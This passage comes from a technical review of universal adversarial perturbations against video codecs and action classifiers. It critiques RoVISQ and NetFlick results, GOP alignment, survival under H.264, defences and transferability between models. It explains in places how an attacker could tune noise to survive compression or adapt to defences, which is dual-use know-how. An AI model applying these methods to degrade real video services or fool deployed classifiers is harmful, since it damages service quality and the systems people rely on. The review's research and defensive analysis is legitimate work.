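
They also asked 55 people to rate visible noise from 1 (none) to 5 (bad enough to stop watching). The original videos received a 1 in 82.2 percent of ratings. Under the quality attack, 79.3 percent of ratings were 4 or 5, and under the RD attack, 61.1 percent were 5, so the damage was plainly visible after decoding. However, they didn't collect ratings for videos with Gaussian noise, and they don't specify whether the attacked videos carried tailored or universal noise.

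### Unseen codecs, H.264 and H.265

The six unseen learned codecs are modified versions of the three surrogate codecs in the training set. In one, for example, DVC's motion-estimation network has 15 layers instead of 20. The attacker has no access to the modified codecs' weights, but they closely resemble the surrogates. Chang and colleagues trained each from scratch in the same way as the original and kept its GOP structure, so the experiment does not test a different GOP length.

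The table gives the results of the universal noise on the class C videos. The first column averages over the three codecs used in training, and the second averages over the six modified codecs.

| Noise | Training codecs | Unseen learned codecs | H.264 | H.265 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality attack | −3.1 dB, +20% bits | −2.4 dB, +19% bits | −3.2 dB, +35% bits | −3.5 dB, +46% bits |
| Bandwidth attack | −0.5 dB, +42% bits | −0.9 dB, +31% bits | −1.0 dB, +65% bits | −1.6 dB, +78% bits |
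| RD attack | −3.4 dB, +38% bits | −2.5 dB, +30% bits | −3.5 dB, +62% bits | −3.6 dB, +74% bits |
| Gaussian noise | −1.6 dB, +17% bits | −1.6 dB, +17% bits | −1.3 dB, +46% bits | −1.7 dB, +62% bits |

On the unseen learned codecs, the bandwidth attack increased the number of bits by 29 to 33 percent, and the quality attack reduced quality by about 2.4 dB. On class C videos, the quality attack was 0.7 dB weaker against these codecs than against the training codecs. The paper reports a smaller difference of 0.41 dB because it compares class C results for the unseen codecs with an average over all three sets of videos for the training codecs.

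The paper also describes the attack as weaker on H.264 and H.265 than on learned codecs, although the table shows larger raw changes for H.264 and H.265. The statement may refer to the tailored attacks, which raised the bit rate of the learned codecs more. It also makes more sense if the attack is compared with Gaussian noise. A video with the bandwidth attack takes 22 percent more bits than one with Gaussian noise on the training codecs, 13 percent more on H.264 and 10 percent more on H.265.

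So any noise of this strength would cause most of the 78 percent rise on H.265. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024), a study of a learned codec for still images, similarly reports that attacks made compressed images larger even when they were not designed to. Codecs leave out what they can predict, and added noise is hard to predict.

The effect on picture quality is more specific to the attack. On H.265, the RD attack lowered PSNR by more than twice as much as Gaussian noise did. Chang and colleagues conclude that their noise exploits something that learned and traditional codecs have in common. That is plausible, but the shared feature need not be the GOP. They do not give the GOP length used for H.264 and H.265, so readers cannot tell from these results whether the noise matched the GOP's length or whether that mattered.

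### What does equal length buy?

An attacker should compute the loss over a whole GOP because, as the toy pixel shows, an error can last until the next I frame. A loss that covers only two or three frames would miss most of the error's effect. This is a reason to include more frames in each training example, but it does not determine how many different noise frames the loop should have.

If the noise loop is as long as the group of pictures (GOP), every GOP starts at the same noise frame. With other loop lengths, the starting noise frame can change from one GOP to the next. For example, if the noise repeats every 10 frames and the codec starts a new GOP every 12, the second GOP begins at video frame 13, which carries noise frame 3, a shift of 2. The third begins at video frame 25, which carries noise frame 5, a shift of 4.

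| GOP length | Shift of a 10-frame loop at successive GOPs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, … |
| 12 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, then 0 again |
| 13 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, then 0 again |
| 15 | 0, 5, then 0 again |
| 30 | 0, 0, 0, … |

If the loop is N frames long and the I frames are G frames apart, the number of different shifts is N / gcd(N, G), where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For N = 10 and G = 12, this is 10/2 = 5. With a 10-frame loop, a GOP of 30 frames keeps the shift constant just as a GOP of 10 does, so even a fixed starting point does not require equal lengths.

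RoVISQ's training covers all ten shifts. If it succeeds, the noise works whichever of its frames falls on the I frame, and a drifting starting point does no harm. If some shifts work better than others, equal length makes the result depend on where the stream starts, because a stream that begins at a weak shift stays there in every GOP. With a GOP of 13 frames, it would go through all ten shifts. The average over many streams should be about the same in both cases. Chang and colleagues do not report results for separate shifts, so it is unknown how much they vary.

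A GOP longer than the one used in training also contains positions that the training never covered. This should matter little in non-hierarchical coding, where the training GOP ends at frame 10, because the codec predicts frame 11 from a noisy frame 10 in the same way as it predicted frame 10 from a noisy frame 9. A shorter GOP is even less of a problem, since eight frames coded this way are identical to the first eight frames of a 10-frame GOP. In hierarchical-B coding, however, changing the length moves the middle of the GOP, so the codec uses different reference frames and the noise occurs in combinations that were absent from training.

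Equal length would be most useful to an attacker who could keep the noise aligned with the I frames, where it does the most damage. Chang and colleagues tested this by doubling the strength of their Gaussian noise on I frames and leaving it unchanged on all others. The change affected only about one frame in ten, but it raised the average loss of PSNR from 1.5 to 2.2 dB and the increase in bits from 16 to 32 percent. Part of this effect comes from the I frames themselves, which take more bits than other frames, and part presumably from the frames that depend on them.

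An aligned loop could therefore put its most damaging frame on every I frame. Training with random shifts makes the attack usable without synchronisation, but each noise frame then has to work at every position in the GOP. This removes the best reason for matching the lengths.

The RoVISQ paper does not compare different loop lengths in its main text or appendices. Such a test would vary only the number of noise frames, keeping the training videos, the budget and the span of the loss fixed, and then try each loop on several GOP lengths. Without it, the choice of G frames is a convenient default. Each GOP contains every noise frame exactly once, so all of them receive equal training, and the attacker has one fewer number to choose.

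The TC-UAP method in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* sets the length of its noise separately from the length of its training window. The noise has nine frames, while the window's length depends on how far back the encoder's memory effectively reaches. The same approach would suit a codec, with the attacker training on spans long enough to include most of the dependence between frames and choosing the length of the looped noise by experiment.

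### GOP length outside the laboratory

GOP length is an encoder setting, so it can differ between videos that use the same codec. A short GOP lets viewers join a stream sooner and limits how long errors last, but it needs more I frames, which take more data than other frames. At 30 frames a second, a GOP of 10 has three I frames every second, and a GOP of 60 has one every two seconds. An encoder can also start a new GOP when the scene changes. The length then varies within one video, and no perturbation that loops at a fixed length can match it.

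Chang and colleagues took their GOP lengths of 10 and 11 from earlier research on learned codecs and give no evidence about deployed systems. They argue that an attacker working in real time cannot adapt the noise to the victim's encoding settings. GOP length is one of those settings, but their training varies the coding order and quality, not the length. Varying the length too would be easy and would show whether one looped perturbation can work across many GOP lengths.

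For codecs without a GOP structure, the paper recommends setting G to 1. This makes sense if the codec compresses every frame independently, but it would be poor advice for a codec that begins with one I frame and predicts everything after it. Such a codec has the longest possible chain of dependence between frames, and a loss over single frames would capture none of it.

### NetFlick: the same rule with 30 numbers

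*NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same rule to flickering. As in the attack by Pony and colleagues, every pixel in a frame receives the same three colour offsets. The universal flicker is as long as a GOP of 10 frames, so the whole perturbation is 30 numbers. The loss again sums bits and distortion over each GOP, with penalties for large offsets and abrupt changes. Training again shifts the perturbation in time.

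Flicker is hard for a codec to predict because moving parts of an earlier frame does not change their colour. If the whole picture becomes slightly redder, the prediction is wrong almost everywhere, and the codec has to encode the difference in the residual.

*NetFlick* attacked the DVC codec using Jester videos of hand gestures, with offsets of up to 0.2 of the colour range, or 51 on the 0–255 scale. It reports that the universal flicker lowered PSNR by an average of 13.0 dB on unseen codecs and multiplied the number of bits by 2.34. Random noise lowered PSNR by an average of 10.5 dB and multiplied the bits by 1.6. However, the paper also gives 2.23 as the attack's largest increase in bits, which cannot be lower than the average unless the two figures come from different tests. It does not explain the difference or describe the unseen codecs.

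The comparison with random noise is also weak. Values drawn uniformly between −51 and +51 have on average a third of the power of offsets that are always at the limit. If the decoded video keeps the flicker, that difference alone could lower PSNR by another 4.8 dB, more than the reported gap of 2.5 dB. The penalties probably kept the optimised offsets below the limit, so how much of the gap comes from power is unknown. A fair baseline would use random flicker of the same strength, as Pony and colleagues did.

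In a physical test, a colour LED bulb began to flicker at frame 75 of a recording. PSNR fell by up to 6.5 dB, and the number of bits rose by a factor of up to 1.6. The study rightly compares I frames only with I frames and P frames only with P frames, because I frames always take more bits. It describes the flicker as imperceptible but reports no viewing test, and Pony and colleagues conceded that people can see universal flicker with a similar limit.

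*NetFlick* sets the length to G, as RoVISQ does, but gives no reason for this choice and tests no other length.

### Newer learned codecs

The codecs in these attacks date from 2019 to 2021, and learned compression has improved a great deal since. *Neural Video Compression with Domain Transfer* (2026) compares several codecs from the later DCVC family. For the same PSNR, one of the earlier DCVC codecs needs on average 95 percent more bits than a later one, DCVC-DC, and the paper's own codec needs 6 percent fewer than DCVC-DC.

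Part of the improvement comes from passing more information between frames. According to *ReLViC* (2026), the DCVC-TCM codec passes on features from inside its network as well as the decoded picture, so noise in one frame could reach the next by two routes. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, note a similar trade-off for still images, where making each compressed value depend more on earlier ones can save bits but also spreads errors further.

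Errors build up in these codecs even without an attacker. *Neural Video Compression with Domain Transfer* tracks quality and bit rate over the first 32 frames of a basketball video and lists slower error build-up among its main gains. An attack that relies on errors spreading might have less effect on a codec designed to limit that spread.

Lost data can do far more harm. *Semantic-Aware Neural Video Codec for Error-Resilient Low-Latency Transmission* (2026) tested DCVC-RT, another codec in the family, on five long videos with some of the compressed data missing. Video quality collapsed even when little data was missing, because the decoder needs earlier data to interpret later data. A version without this dependence lost quality gradually.

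This is evidence of strong dependence between frames, but it probably overstates what adversarial noise could do. When data goes missing, the decoder's copy of a frame no longer matches the encoder's, and the encoder keeps predicting from a picture the decoder lacks. Adversarial noise enters before compression, so both have the same damaged copy and the encoder can still correct it by using more bits. None of these newer studies measures how much a universal perturbation would harm such a codec's performance, or whether the perturbation's length would matter.

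## Does the perturbation still fool a classifier after compression and defences?

If an attacker optimises a universal perturbation without a codec, heavy compression can remove nearly all of its effect. Chang and colleagues optimised RoVISQ through a codec, and it still fooled classifiers on most videos. However, they tested classification with only one codec, a learned one, and most real video uses traditional codecs such as H.264.

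### Why compression removes faint noise

Traditional codecs treat each small block of pixels as a mixture of patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checks, and round the strength of each pattern. They usually round fine patterns more coarsely, because people are less likely to notice the errors. JPEG does this to the picture itself, while H.264 and H.265 do it to the residual.

If noise raises every pixel in a plain grey block of 8 by 8 pixels by 10, all of it goes into the uniform pattern, at a strength of 80 on the usual scale. A codec that rounds this strength to a multiple of 16 keeps all of the noise. If the noise raises or lowers each pixel by 10 at random, it spreads over all 64 patterns, with a typical strength of 10 in each. A codec that rounds the strengths of the fine patterns to multiples of 60 stores nearly all of them as zero.

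Learned codecs have no fixed list of patterns, but they also save bits by dropping fine detail. Chang and colleagues compared attacked videos before and after compression with DVC and saw texture and fine detail disappear, which they say is why earlier attacks fail.

Optimising the noise through the codec helps because it favours changes that survive compression. Suppose that raising one pixel by 1 lowers the correct label's lead by 4 points, while raising the pixel next to it by 1 increases the lead by 2. An attacker who ignores compression raises the first pixel by ε and lowers its neighbour by ε, which cuts the lead by 6 points per unit of ε. If the codec then stores only the average of the two pixels, the noise cancels out and the lead stays the same. An attacker who computes the gradient through this codec raises both pixels by ε instead, which cuts the lead by only 2 points per unit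 of ε but still works in full after compression.

Rounding makes such gradients hard to compute, since a small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Learned codecs are easier to attack in this respect because their designers use a smooth substitute for rounding to get the gradients they need for training. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker may not have the exact parameters of a deployed codec, so the attacker may have to compute the noise on a surrogate codec and rely on it transferring to the deployed one.

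### Three classifiers behind a learned codec

To attack classifiers, Chang and colleagues added a term to RoVISQ's codec loss. The term measures how far the probability of the original label exceeds that of the most likely other label after the codec decodes the video. They attacked I3D, SlowFast and TPN on UCF-101 and Jester, with ε set to 10/255. In each test, the attacker added the noise to a video already compressed with DVC, then compressed the result with DVC again before the classifier received it.

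With full access to the classifier, the universal version of the bandwidth attack succeeded on up to 85.4 percent of UCF-101 videos and 87.5 percent of Jester videos. Noise tailored to each video succeeded about 96 percent of the time.

Chang and colleagues also computed the universal noise on one classifier and tested it on another. They compared it with U3D, the procedural noise of Xie and colleagues. The table gives success rates on Jester. Each RoVISQ range covers two surrogate classifiers.

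| Victim model | Attack | λ = 256 (strongest compression) | λ = 512 | λ = 1024 | λ = 2048 (weakest compression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPN | U3D | 7.4% | 17.5% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
| TPN | RoVISQ | 71.3–73.2% | 76.9–77.8% | 79.6–80.6% | 81.5–82.4% |
| SlowFast | U3D | 10.2% | 24.1% | 37.0% | 60.2% |
| SlowFast | RoVISQ | 73.2–74.1% | 75.0–76.9% | 78.7–80.6% | 81.5–82.4% |
| I3D | U3D | 6.5% | 16.7% | 39.8% | 48.1% |
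| I3D | RoVISQ | 70.4–72.2% | 74.1–76.9% | 76.9–81.5% | 80.6–83.3% |

RoVISQ's success rate fell by about 10 points between the weakest and the strongest compression, while U3D's fell by 29 to 50. GeoTrap, a query-based attack that Chang and colleagues included for comparison, did about as badly as U3D, with a success rate of 6 to 11 percent at the strongest compression. RoVISQ's RD version, which can change both quality and bit rate, did better than the bandwidth attack and reached 91.6 percent on an unseen classifier.

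U3D may have had no effect under the strongest compression (λ = 256). Chang and colleagues define success as the share of test videos that the classifier mislabels. Taken literally, this includes videos it mislabels even without the perturbation. The three classifiers mislabel 8.8 to 10.5 percent of clean Jester videos, and U3D's success rates under this compression are slightly lower than that.

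Each rate comes from only 108 videos, four for each of Jester's 27 gestures, so it could be off by about 8 points in either direction, which is too little to explain a gap of 22 points or more between the two attacks. A second table in the paper's appendix gives lower U3D results for I3D at the two weaker compression settings (19.4 and 36.1 percent). They are identical to the TPN figures, so they are probably a copying error.

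### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison favours RoVISQ, because Chang and colleagues optimised only their own noise through a codec. They used DVC for both the optimisation and the test, with the same four values of λ. They call this a black-box test, but only the classifier is hidden from the attacker. The noise limits may also have differed, since Xie and colleagues used 8 out of 255 in their main tests and RoVISQ used 10.

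The results are still good evidence that an attacker can prepare noise for a known codec. They are weaker evidence that RoVISQ's method is better than U3D's, because nobody prepared U3D's noise for the codec. This would be easy to do because U3D's parameter search needs no gradients, so an attacker could compress each candidate with a real codec, even H.264, before measuring how much it disturbs the surrogate. Testing RoVISQ's noise with the codec left out of the optimisation would also show how much of its advantage comes from including the codec.

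Flickering is a simpler way to get noise through a codec, because it changes the colour of a whole frame and has no fine detail to lose. In *NetFlick*, Chang and colleagues computed a universal flicker on one classifier and tested it on another, again with DVC and Jester. It succeeded on 83.3 percent of videos with SlowFast, 85.1 percent with I3D and 86.1 percent with TPN. But the flicker's colour offsets could be five times as large as RoVISQ's. *NetFlick* also gives no classification results for random flicker, which fooled I3D about half the time in tests by Pony and colleagues.

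### H.264 and re-encoding by platforms

RoVISQ reports only picture quality and bit rate for H.264 and H.265. Chang and colleagues did not run a classifier on videos decoded with these codecs, so the success rates of 70 to 83 percent apply only to DVC. The noise does lower the PSNR of the decoded videos, but a lower PSNR does not necessarily change a classifier's prediction.

Learned codecs may also remove less noise than traditional ones. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compared codecs on attacked photographs of faces, each compressed to 512 or 1,024 bytes. Traditional codecs removed much more of the noise at the smaller size, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every test. The study's own learned codecs removed about the same amount at both sizes, and removed the least at 512 bytes when the noise was strong. U3D's success rate fell steeply as DVC compression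 increased, which does not fit this pattern. The face study is therefore a reason to test RoVISQ on H.264, but not enough to predict the result.

The closest evidence on H.264 comes from noise tailored to single clips. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that flag AI-generated video. Some attacks made a detector miss a generated clip, and others made it flag a real one. The noise limit was between 1 and 4 out of 255, well below RoVISQ's 10. They then re-encoded every successfully attacked clip, once with H.264 at its default quality and once with an imitation of a platform's processing that shrinks the clip to a height of 360 pixels, compresses it more heavily and enlarges it again.

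| Detector | Aim of the attack | Attacks that survived default H.264 | Attacks that survived platform processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Hide a generated clip | 74% | 45% |
| STREAM | Get a real clip flagged | 53% | 20% |
| Tau-Anchor | Hide a generated clip | 84% | 14% |

STREAM is an existing detector that reads the compressed video stream, and Tau-Anchor is a detector that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The 74 percent overstates how well the noise survived, because default H.264 alone made STREAM miss 19 percent of the generated clips. The 53 percent is a better measure, because compression alone made STREAM flag only 1 percent of the real clips. On three other detectors, only 12 to 39 percent of the attacks on real clips survived default H.264.

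Ordinary H.264 compression often leaves even very faint noise effective, and shrinking the video removes much more of it. RoVISQ's stronger noise might survive more often, but it is not tailored to each clip. The encoding conditions also differed from a real upload. Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked 11 frames sampled at about 8 per second, so neighbouring frames differed more than in ordinary video.

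Another test used an attacker who expects the platform's processing. This attacker ran clips with candidate noise through the processing and checked the detector's score, up to 1,000 times for each noise limit. Preparing for compression helped against STREAM, which the attack caused to flag 38 percent of real clips at a limit of 4, but not against Tau-Anchor, where it hid none of 34 generated clips.

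### Adversarial training, JPEG and denoising

Chang and colleagues tested three defences on UCF-101. Adversarial training retrains the model on attacked videos with their correct labels. The JPEG defence compresses each frame as a still image before the video codec runs. The denoising defence uses ViDeNN, a neural network that removes camera noise from video. In the table, the bandwidth attack has full access to the undefended classifier.

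| Classifier | Defence | Accuracy on clean video | Success of tailored noise | Success of universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | None | 85.4% | 96.1% | 80.4% |
| SlowFast | Adversarial training | 74.1% | 67.1% | 53.2% |
| SlowFast | JPEG | 80.2% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| SlowFast | Denoising | 77.9% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| TPN | None | 74.3% | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| TPN | Adversarial training | 64.2% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
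| TPN | JPEG | 71.8% | 70.9% | 61.2% |
| TPN | Denoising | 70.3% | 71.8% | 63.8% |
| I3D | None | 71.7% | 96.3% | 80.7% |
| I3D | Adversarial training | 63.7% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| I3D | JPEG | 64.3% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| I3D | Denoising | 65.9% | 82.7% | 68.5% |

Adversarial training lowered the success of universal noise the most, by 15 to 27 points, but it also caused the largest drop in accuracy on clean video, 8.0 to 11.3 points. JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 7.4 points and denoising by 4.0 to 7.5. The test used one video for each of the 101 actions, so the small differences between JPEG and denoising mean little.

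Chang and colleagues conclude that their attacks are resilient to these defences, which is fair in that the universal noise still succeeded more than half the time in every case. But if the success rates include videos that the classifier already got wrong, the defences worked better than they appear to in the table. Without a defence, SlowFast mislabels 14.6 percent of clean videos, so the attack would add errors on about 66 percent of videos. After adversarial training, it mislabels 25.9 percent of clean videos, and the attack would add errors on only about 27 percent of videos.

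Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean videos depends on how common attacks are. On the same reading, it raises SlowFast's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on attacked videos and lowers it by 11.3 points on clean ones. It would therefore reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 29 percent of all videos carried the perturbation. Below that rate, a defender might still accept the extra errors if those caused by an attacker did much more harm than ordinary ones.

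On Jester, adversarial training reduced the success rate of universal noise from 83.6 to 64.3 percent on SlowFast, from 82.6 to 68.3 percent on TPN and from 86.5 to 56.8 percent on I3D. Clean accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points. I3D benefited most on Jester and least on UCF-101, so these results don't show which classifier is easiest to defend.

JPEG removes only part of the attack's effect, probably because noise that can survive DVC has little of the fine detail that JPEG discards. Chang and colleagues add that JPEG processes each frame separately and so cannot stop errors from spreading between frames. They also consider ViDeNN too slow for live video.

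The defences did even less to protect picture quality: attacked videos had lower measured quality with either defence than without one. Without a defence, the universal quality attack left the class C videos at 28.2 dB after DVC. With denoising, they ended up at 27.0 dB. Adversarial training of the codec reduced the attack's effect but also lowered the quality of clean video, so the attacked videos ended up at 26.7 dB.

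### Attackers who adapt

In these tests, the defender trained on examples of the attack, but Chang and colleagues don't describe the attacker recomputing the noise against the defended classifier. An attacker who knows about the defence could treat it as part of the victim model, as RoVISQ does with the codec. If P is the defence and f is the classifier, the attacker would optimise the noise against f(P(V + δ)) instead of f(V + δ).

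*Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) tested adversarial noise on video-language models. The attack included two simple defences in its optimisation, halving each frame's height and width and averaging neighbouring pixels, and the noise stayed effective against both. The paper also converted attacked videos to another file format, but it used FFV1, a lossless codec, so that test does not show whether the noise survives ordinary compression.

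More elaborate defences are designed to block this kind of optimisation. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates video by removing noise step by step. The defence encodes the incoming video as a latent, covers the adversarial noise with a different kind of noise, and then removes both. While removing them, it adjusts the intermediate results to preserve the original scene and keep neighbouring frames consistent. The classifier labels several of these intermediate results, and the defence uses the majority label. The classifier does not need retraining.

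Attackers can work around each obstacle this creates. If the defence has no usable gradient, they can run it normally but compute the gradient as if the defence had left the video unchanged. If the defence makes random choices, they can average the gradient over many runs. If the full calculation needs too much memory, they can compute it in segments. Jiang and colleagues say that earlier purification defences for video lost much of their effect against attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested VideoPure against several such attacks and found that it did better overall than other purification methods.

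However, the attacks used to test VideoPure compute new noise for each video, so the results do not show how well it removes a universal perturbation. An attacker making a universal perturbation would have to optimise through the diffusion model for many videos, but only once, whereas the defender would have to run the model on every clip.

Shuffling the frames takes much less computation. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) tested it, along with JPEG, against attacks on systems that search for videos by text. The study's own attack held up 7 to 10 points better than two rivals. Shuffling could be more of a problem for universal noise that changes over time. A 16-frame loop has only 16 possible shifts, which an attacker can cover in training, but 16 frames can appear in about 21 trillion orders. If the attacker repeats one noise image on every frame, shuffling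 does not affect the noise. Shuffling can also reduce the classifier's accuracy on actions that depend on the order of events.

A defender could also exploit the fact that this noise repeats, unlike noise tailored to each video. With a 10-frame loop at 30 frames a second, each noise frame recurs three times a second. Averaging every tenth frame over a long recording would blur moving objects but preserve the noise, and subtracting the average of all frames would then remove the fixed background. If a pixel's ordinary brightness varies by about 30 from one repetition to the next, averaging 900 repetitions reduces that variation to about 1, well below noise of 10. This takes five minutes of video, or longer in practice because nearby frames are similar.

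RoVISQ's defence tests do not include this method, which has some limits. A single repeated noise image would disappear along with the fixed background, and an attacker could switch between several perturbations. Picture quality also rises and falls slightly within each GOP, so a loop as long as the GOP would be harder to distinguish from normal compression effects.

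## What decides whether it works on a model the attacker has never seen?

Transfer depends mainly on how much the victim model has in common with the surrogate. Success rates are very high when the two share an architecture or pretrained weights, and much lower when they share neither. The usual explanation is that networks learn similar features and that a universal perturbation acts as a strong feature of its own. There is good evidence that the perturbation dominates the surrogate's response, but weaker evidence that other networks respond to it in the same way.

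### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave the image classifier VGG19 a photograph, a perturbation, and the sum of the two. For each, they recorded the network's raw scores for all 1,000 labels. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum followed those for each part, using the Pearson correlation:

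PCC(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y).

A correlation of 1 means that two lists of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The measure was tested on 1,000 sums, each made by adding two photographs together. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of its two photographs, and the correlation correctly identified which one 96 percent of the time.

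They then added a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion". The scores for the combined image followed the perturbation's scores and had almost no correlation with the photograph's. When they added Gaussian noise instead, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the colour range, the correlation with the photograph's scores was 0.91. In the data-free experiments on images, the photograph also had little influence once a universal perturbation was added. A perturbation tailored to one photograph changed the label, but the scores still followed the photograph more than the perturbation.

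Untargeted universal perturbations, which most video attacks use, dominated less strongly than targeted ones. For a perturbation to transfer, a second network also has to respond to the same feature.

The standard argument that a perturbation will transfer to an unseen model relies on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. If two networks learn the same patterns from similar data, a perturbation that exploits them should fool both. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested how much of these patterns universal perturbations contain. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result. Since the labels were otherwise random, the network could learn to predict them only from the perturbations.

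A network trained on perturbations tailored to individual images reached 74.5 percent accuracy on ordinary test images from ten classes, where guessing would score 10 percent. Training on universal perturbations gave only 23.2 percent. Accuracy also fell as each perturbation was computed on more images, from 57.4 percent with eight images to 21.8 percent with 32. In a direct test, targeted universal perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 transferred less well than tailored ones, both to another ResNet-18 and to VGG16.

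So a perturbation can dominate the surrogate's response without being a feature that other networks share. Video results are consistent with this. Wang, Guo and Wang, in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, ran the image-based attack I2V separately on each UCF-101 video and fooled six unseen classifiers 61 percent of the time on average. Kim and colleagues tested a universal version of I2V with the same type of surrogate, budget and victim architectures, and it succeeded 30 percent of the time. The two studies used different test videos, but the gap is large.

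### Interference and timing

Another explanation starts from how networks store features. A layer that outputs d numbers can represent more than d features if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference. If the features have strengths a₁ to a_M and unit directions v₁ to v_M, the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ), for all i ≠ j.

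Suppose features 1 and 2 lie at 60 degrees to each other in the surrogate model. Raising feature 1 by 1 raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.5. If the angle is 120 degrees in the victim model, the same change lowers the reading by 0.5, so an attack meant to raise feature 2 has the opposite effect.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how often attacks transfer between small synthetic networks that had to fit, for example, seven classes into two dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33 percent. A stronger correlation across all classes made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way and raised the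 rate to 98 percent. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, even on the network they were made for.

They also found similar interference patterns in image classifiers trained from different random seeds, but the transfer rates come from the synthetic networks and from perturbations made for single inputs. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also offers superposition as an explanation of transfer, but its evidence that changing superposition changes robustness comes only from toy models.

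The superposition account is compatible with the shared-features account, since both predict that perturbations transfer better between networks trained on similar data. They differ on why a perturbation works. Under superposition, it can exploit accidental overlaps between features and doesn't have to contain a pattern useful for classification.

Video classifiers also differ in which frames they rely on. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, ranked the frames of 400 clips by their importance to each of six classifiers. One of their three measures replaced a frame with black and recorded how much the loss rose. The rankings correlated only weakly between classifiers, so noise tuned to the frames one model relies on may miss those that matter to another.

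Wang and colleagues measured how similar adjacent frames' features are in four image classifiers and in the video classifier TPN-101. The image classifiers' values correlated strongly with TPN-101's, with coefficients from 0.91 to 0.997. This may help explain why image classifiers work as surrogates for video models, although the comparison covers only one video model.

### Architecture

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on universal perturbations, in the baselines they compared with their own image-based method. They computed perturbations on video classifiers trained on UCF-101, with ε = 16, and tested them on classifiers trained on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. One baseline is the ordinary iterative attack. The other adds the time shifts that Wei and colleagues devised for single videos:

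g = Σ wᵢ · S₋ᵢ( ∇J( Sᵢ(V + δ) ) ), for i = −L, …, L.

Here Sᵢ shifts the whole perturbed clip by i frames, ∇J is the gradient of the loss, S₋ᵢ returns that gradient to the original frame order, and the weights wᵢ are larger for smaller shifts. The noise moves with the video, whereas training for unsynchronised perturbations moves it relative to the video. This is meant to make the gradient depend less on the frames the surrogate relies on most.

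The table gives success rates. "Other designs" is the average over the four victims that do not share the surrogate's design.

| Surrogate | Time shifts | Kinetics: same design, 101 layers | Kinetics: same design, 50 layers | Kinetics: other designs | UCF-101: other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-101 | No | 98.6% | 76.1% | 48.2% | 14.3% |
| SlowFast-101 | Yes | 98.7% | 75.9% | 62.7% | 32.3% |
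| TPN-101 | No | 80.0% | 62.9% | 54.2% | 21.1% |
| TPN-101 | Yes | 44.7% | 48.9% | 48.2% | 13.8% |
| NonLocal-101 | No | 81.3% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| NonLocal-101 | Yes | 80.5% | 67.4% | 59.2% | 21.0% |

Without time shifts, the SlowFast-101 perturbation fools SlowFast-101 on Kinetics 98.6 percent of the time, but it fools TPN and NonLocal models only 46 to 50 percent of the time. Time shifts raise the rates for TPN and NonLocal models to between 59 and 67 percent.

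The 98.6 percent may not measure transfer. The paper's table lists the surrogate as trained on UCF-101 and the victim as trained on Kinetics, but its caption calls the two models identical. If the caption is right, this is a white-box result. The results for the other two surrogates make the row label more believable, because their perturbations fool the same architecture 95 to 98 percent of the time on UCF-101 but only 80 to 81 percent on Kinetics, where classifiers are otherwise easier to fool. Even if the label is right, the surrogate and victim may still have a common origin, because developers often start training on a small dataset such as UCF-101 from weights learned on Kinetics.

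On UCF-101, the perturbation computed on SlowFast-101 without time shifts has little effect on models with other designs. Its success rate is 8.6 percent against TPN-101, which already misclassifies 6.4 percent of clean videos, and 14.1 percent against NonLocal-101, which already misclassifies 11.6 percent.

When the surrogate is TPN-101, time shifts lower the average over all six Kinetics victims from 60.0 to 47.7 percent. Wei and colleagues also found that shifts helped little with this surrogate, and concluded that TPN-101 is less sensitive to temporal patterns. That could explain why shifts don't help, but not why they make the attack worse. On UCF-101, the shifted attack fooled TPN-101 itself only 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent for the unshifted one. The optimisation therefore failed on the surrogate, so the result gives little information about transfer.

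Transfer is also asymmetric. On Kinetics, the unshifted TPN-101 perturbation fools NonLocal-101 48.5 percent of the time, while the NonLocal-101 perturbation fools TPN-101 37.9 percent. Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain this difference. Models also differ in how well they serve as surrogates and how hard they are to fool.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

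How the attacker optimises can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. Wei and colleagues found that attacks with one large step usually transferred better than attacks with ten small ones. With NonLocal-101 as the surrogate and time shifts in both cases, the average success rates were 66.8 percent for one step and 51.4 percent for ten. The extra steps fit the noise more closely to the surrogate. Computing a universal perturbation on more videos does not prevent this, because all the gradients still come from one network.

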